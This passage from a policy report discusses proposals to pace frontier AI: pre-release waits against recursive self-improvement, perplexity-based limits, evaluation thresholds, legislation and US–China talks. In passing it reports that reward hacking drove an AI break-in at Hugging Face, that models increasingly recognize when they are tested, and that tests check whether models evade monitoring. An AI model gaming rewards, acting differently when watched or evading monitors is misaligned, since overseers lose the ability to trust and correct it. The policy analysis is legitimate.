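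OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since started building a body of this kind, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reports. Austin objects that FINRA works because the SEC oversees it, and that the new authority has no such overseer. Without one, a company that disliked a test result could presumably ignore it or leave the authority.

OpenAI had also published a broader policy framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out how federal law should displace state law in much more detail than how to measure models, set thresholds or qualify assessors. The other plans have the same gap, so even if Congress created an agency next year, the agency could not apply a standard until someone wrote one.

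### Blocking a model before its release

All three proposals started with model releases, although Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) emphasized that Hassabis also wanted his proposed watchdog to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if necessary. A release test comes too late to prevent an accident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, extended his plan to the period before release. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and officials could stop either activity. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's. If a model was much more capable than its predecessors, its developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation,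 and the regulator could extend the wait.

The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. It would give researchers time to study each model before it helped to build another. Over four generations, 90-day waits would delay a developer by almost a year if it could do nothing else useful in the meantime.

Anthropic is trying a weaker version, with a 14-day wait. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment, and Mynavi News reported that it might wait longer if the work wasn't good enough by then. These are real delays for a company that had just sold shares to the public, but Anthropic's executives decide how long they last, and Amodei wants a law to change that.

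Some critics think Amodei should go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who wants to "ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Amodei thinks a halt would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian governments might then build the most powerful systems first.

### Bills in Congress

A bill from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Elected legislators would then have answered Weinberg's question by deciding that no company may impose this risk, though someone would still have to decide which models count as superintelligence.

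An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is closer to the other proposals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers would have to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines an advanced model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same figure, which may now be too high. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He said better algorithms have produced much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese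 news report. Anthropic recommends a lower threshold. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks the company trains its models more efficiently.

Congress has passed neither bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported on November 30 that AI legislation had largely stalled under Republican control. Democrats will take over both chambers in January, when any bill that has not become law will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The new majority could pass one, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Trump has been hostile to slowing AI. In the weeks before the White House accord, he threatened companies that tried to slow it with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power."

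### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On the day Amodei published his principles, Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, proposed a different kind of restriction, with limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

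The two men suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token, the small piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that it reads and writes. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that came next in a text. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which is the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

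Developers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

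He likes perplexity because it is still informative, while other tests have become too easy. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI much better, for example with a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He has not said where that limit should be.

Pachocki also lists several weaknesses. OpenAI measured these scores on its own private code, and other companies use different data, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI may not mean the same thing at Google. Nobody knows how low the score can go. Perplexity also misses abilities that a model gains after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text.

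In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data and released Anthropic's own loss curve, but focused on that last weakness. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

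| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, even though their ability scores rose from 130 to 140.

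Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure, for instance by stopping pretraining just short of the limit and getting the missing ability from reinforcement learning. Relying on reinforcement learning leads to his third objection, that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developer never intended. Such reward hacking drove the attack on Hugging Face. Larger pretrained models also behaved slightly better in Anthropic's recent tests. The average score for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, though Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

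These objections are strong against a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI did not propose one. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait before a new model helps to build its successor. He agrees with Pachocki on the underlying danger that more capable base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, but he thinks stronger monitors can still catch particular kinds of misbehavior.

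### Executives are proposing their own limits

Kaplan, Pachocki and the chief executives are choosing the measures that would restrict their own companies. They have relevant knowledge, and some of their proposals would hurt them. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but had improved hugely by GPT-6.2, and that the company has a still better model internally. A perplexity limit could therefore restrict OpenAI quite soon. Publishing the data also helped its competitors.

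But a sincere company can still choose a limit it finds comfortable. Outsiders with enough data could check scientifically how perplexity relates to ability, but where to set the limit and when to raise it depend on how much risk people will accept. Altman and Brockman write that "society must answer" how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they name no public body that would set the limit, check a company's figures or stop a company that exceeded it.

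Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had been more specific about enforcement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and might take a global surveillance regime, but they proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested limiting how fast AI could improve each year.

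The companies could also get into legal trouble by agreeing on limits among themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The White House accord appears to approve regular meetings on safety standards, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several of the companies that signed it. Austin suspects that officials could use this arrangement to choose which cooperation to permit and to punish any slowdown they dislike.

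### Objections to officials and to closed meetings

A government veto can also be abused. The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, now vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate." The FTC has also signaled it might treat ideological bias in AI as a deceptive business practice. Because people use AI to write, learn and argue, Cato fears that officials could block a model for being "too woke" and call it a safety measure.

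This objection is stronger against an unwritten power than against public control in general. A law could require officials to identify a specific danger, explain their evidence and defend the decision before a judge. Anthropic's framework leans toward requirements like these. A new standards body would not be enough by itself because, as TechCentral noted, the government would keep its export-control powers and could still act outside the agreed process.

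Austin objects that the public has no part in these decisions, whether executives or officials make them. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation and 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction to allow time for safeguards. Austin also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development."

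The polls show broad support for rules that the companies don't control. It is less clear from them who the public thinks should hold the veto, since someone who wants independent standards could prefer an agency, a court or a private certifier. The support for a pause is harder for the industry's leaders to accommodate, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want development to continue.

### What the United States and China have agreed

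American limits on AI would achieve less if Chinese developers ignored them. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. That month, Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to regular talks on AI (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

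Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account of the talks, China said AI should remain "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

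A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, even without a treaty. The two governments have not announced a common risk threshold or any arrangement that lets one inspect or block the other's models. Hassabis wants his standards to cover every frontier model sold in the United States, wherever it was developed, but he does not explain how an American body would get Chinese companies to submit theirs for testing. Some of those companies publish their models' files for anyone to download, and neither government can recall a model once people have copied its files. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI more secure.
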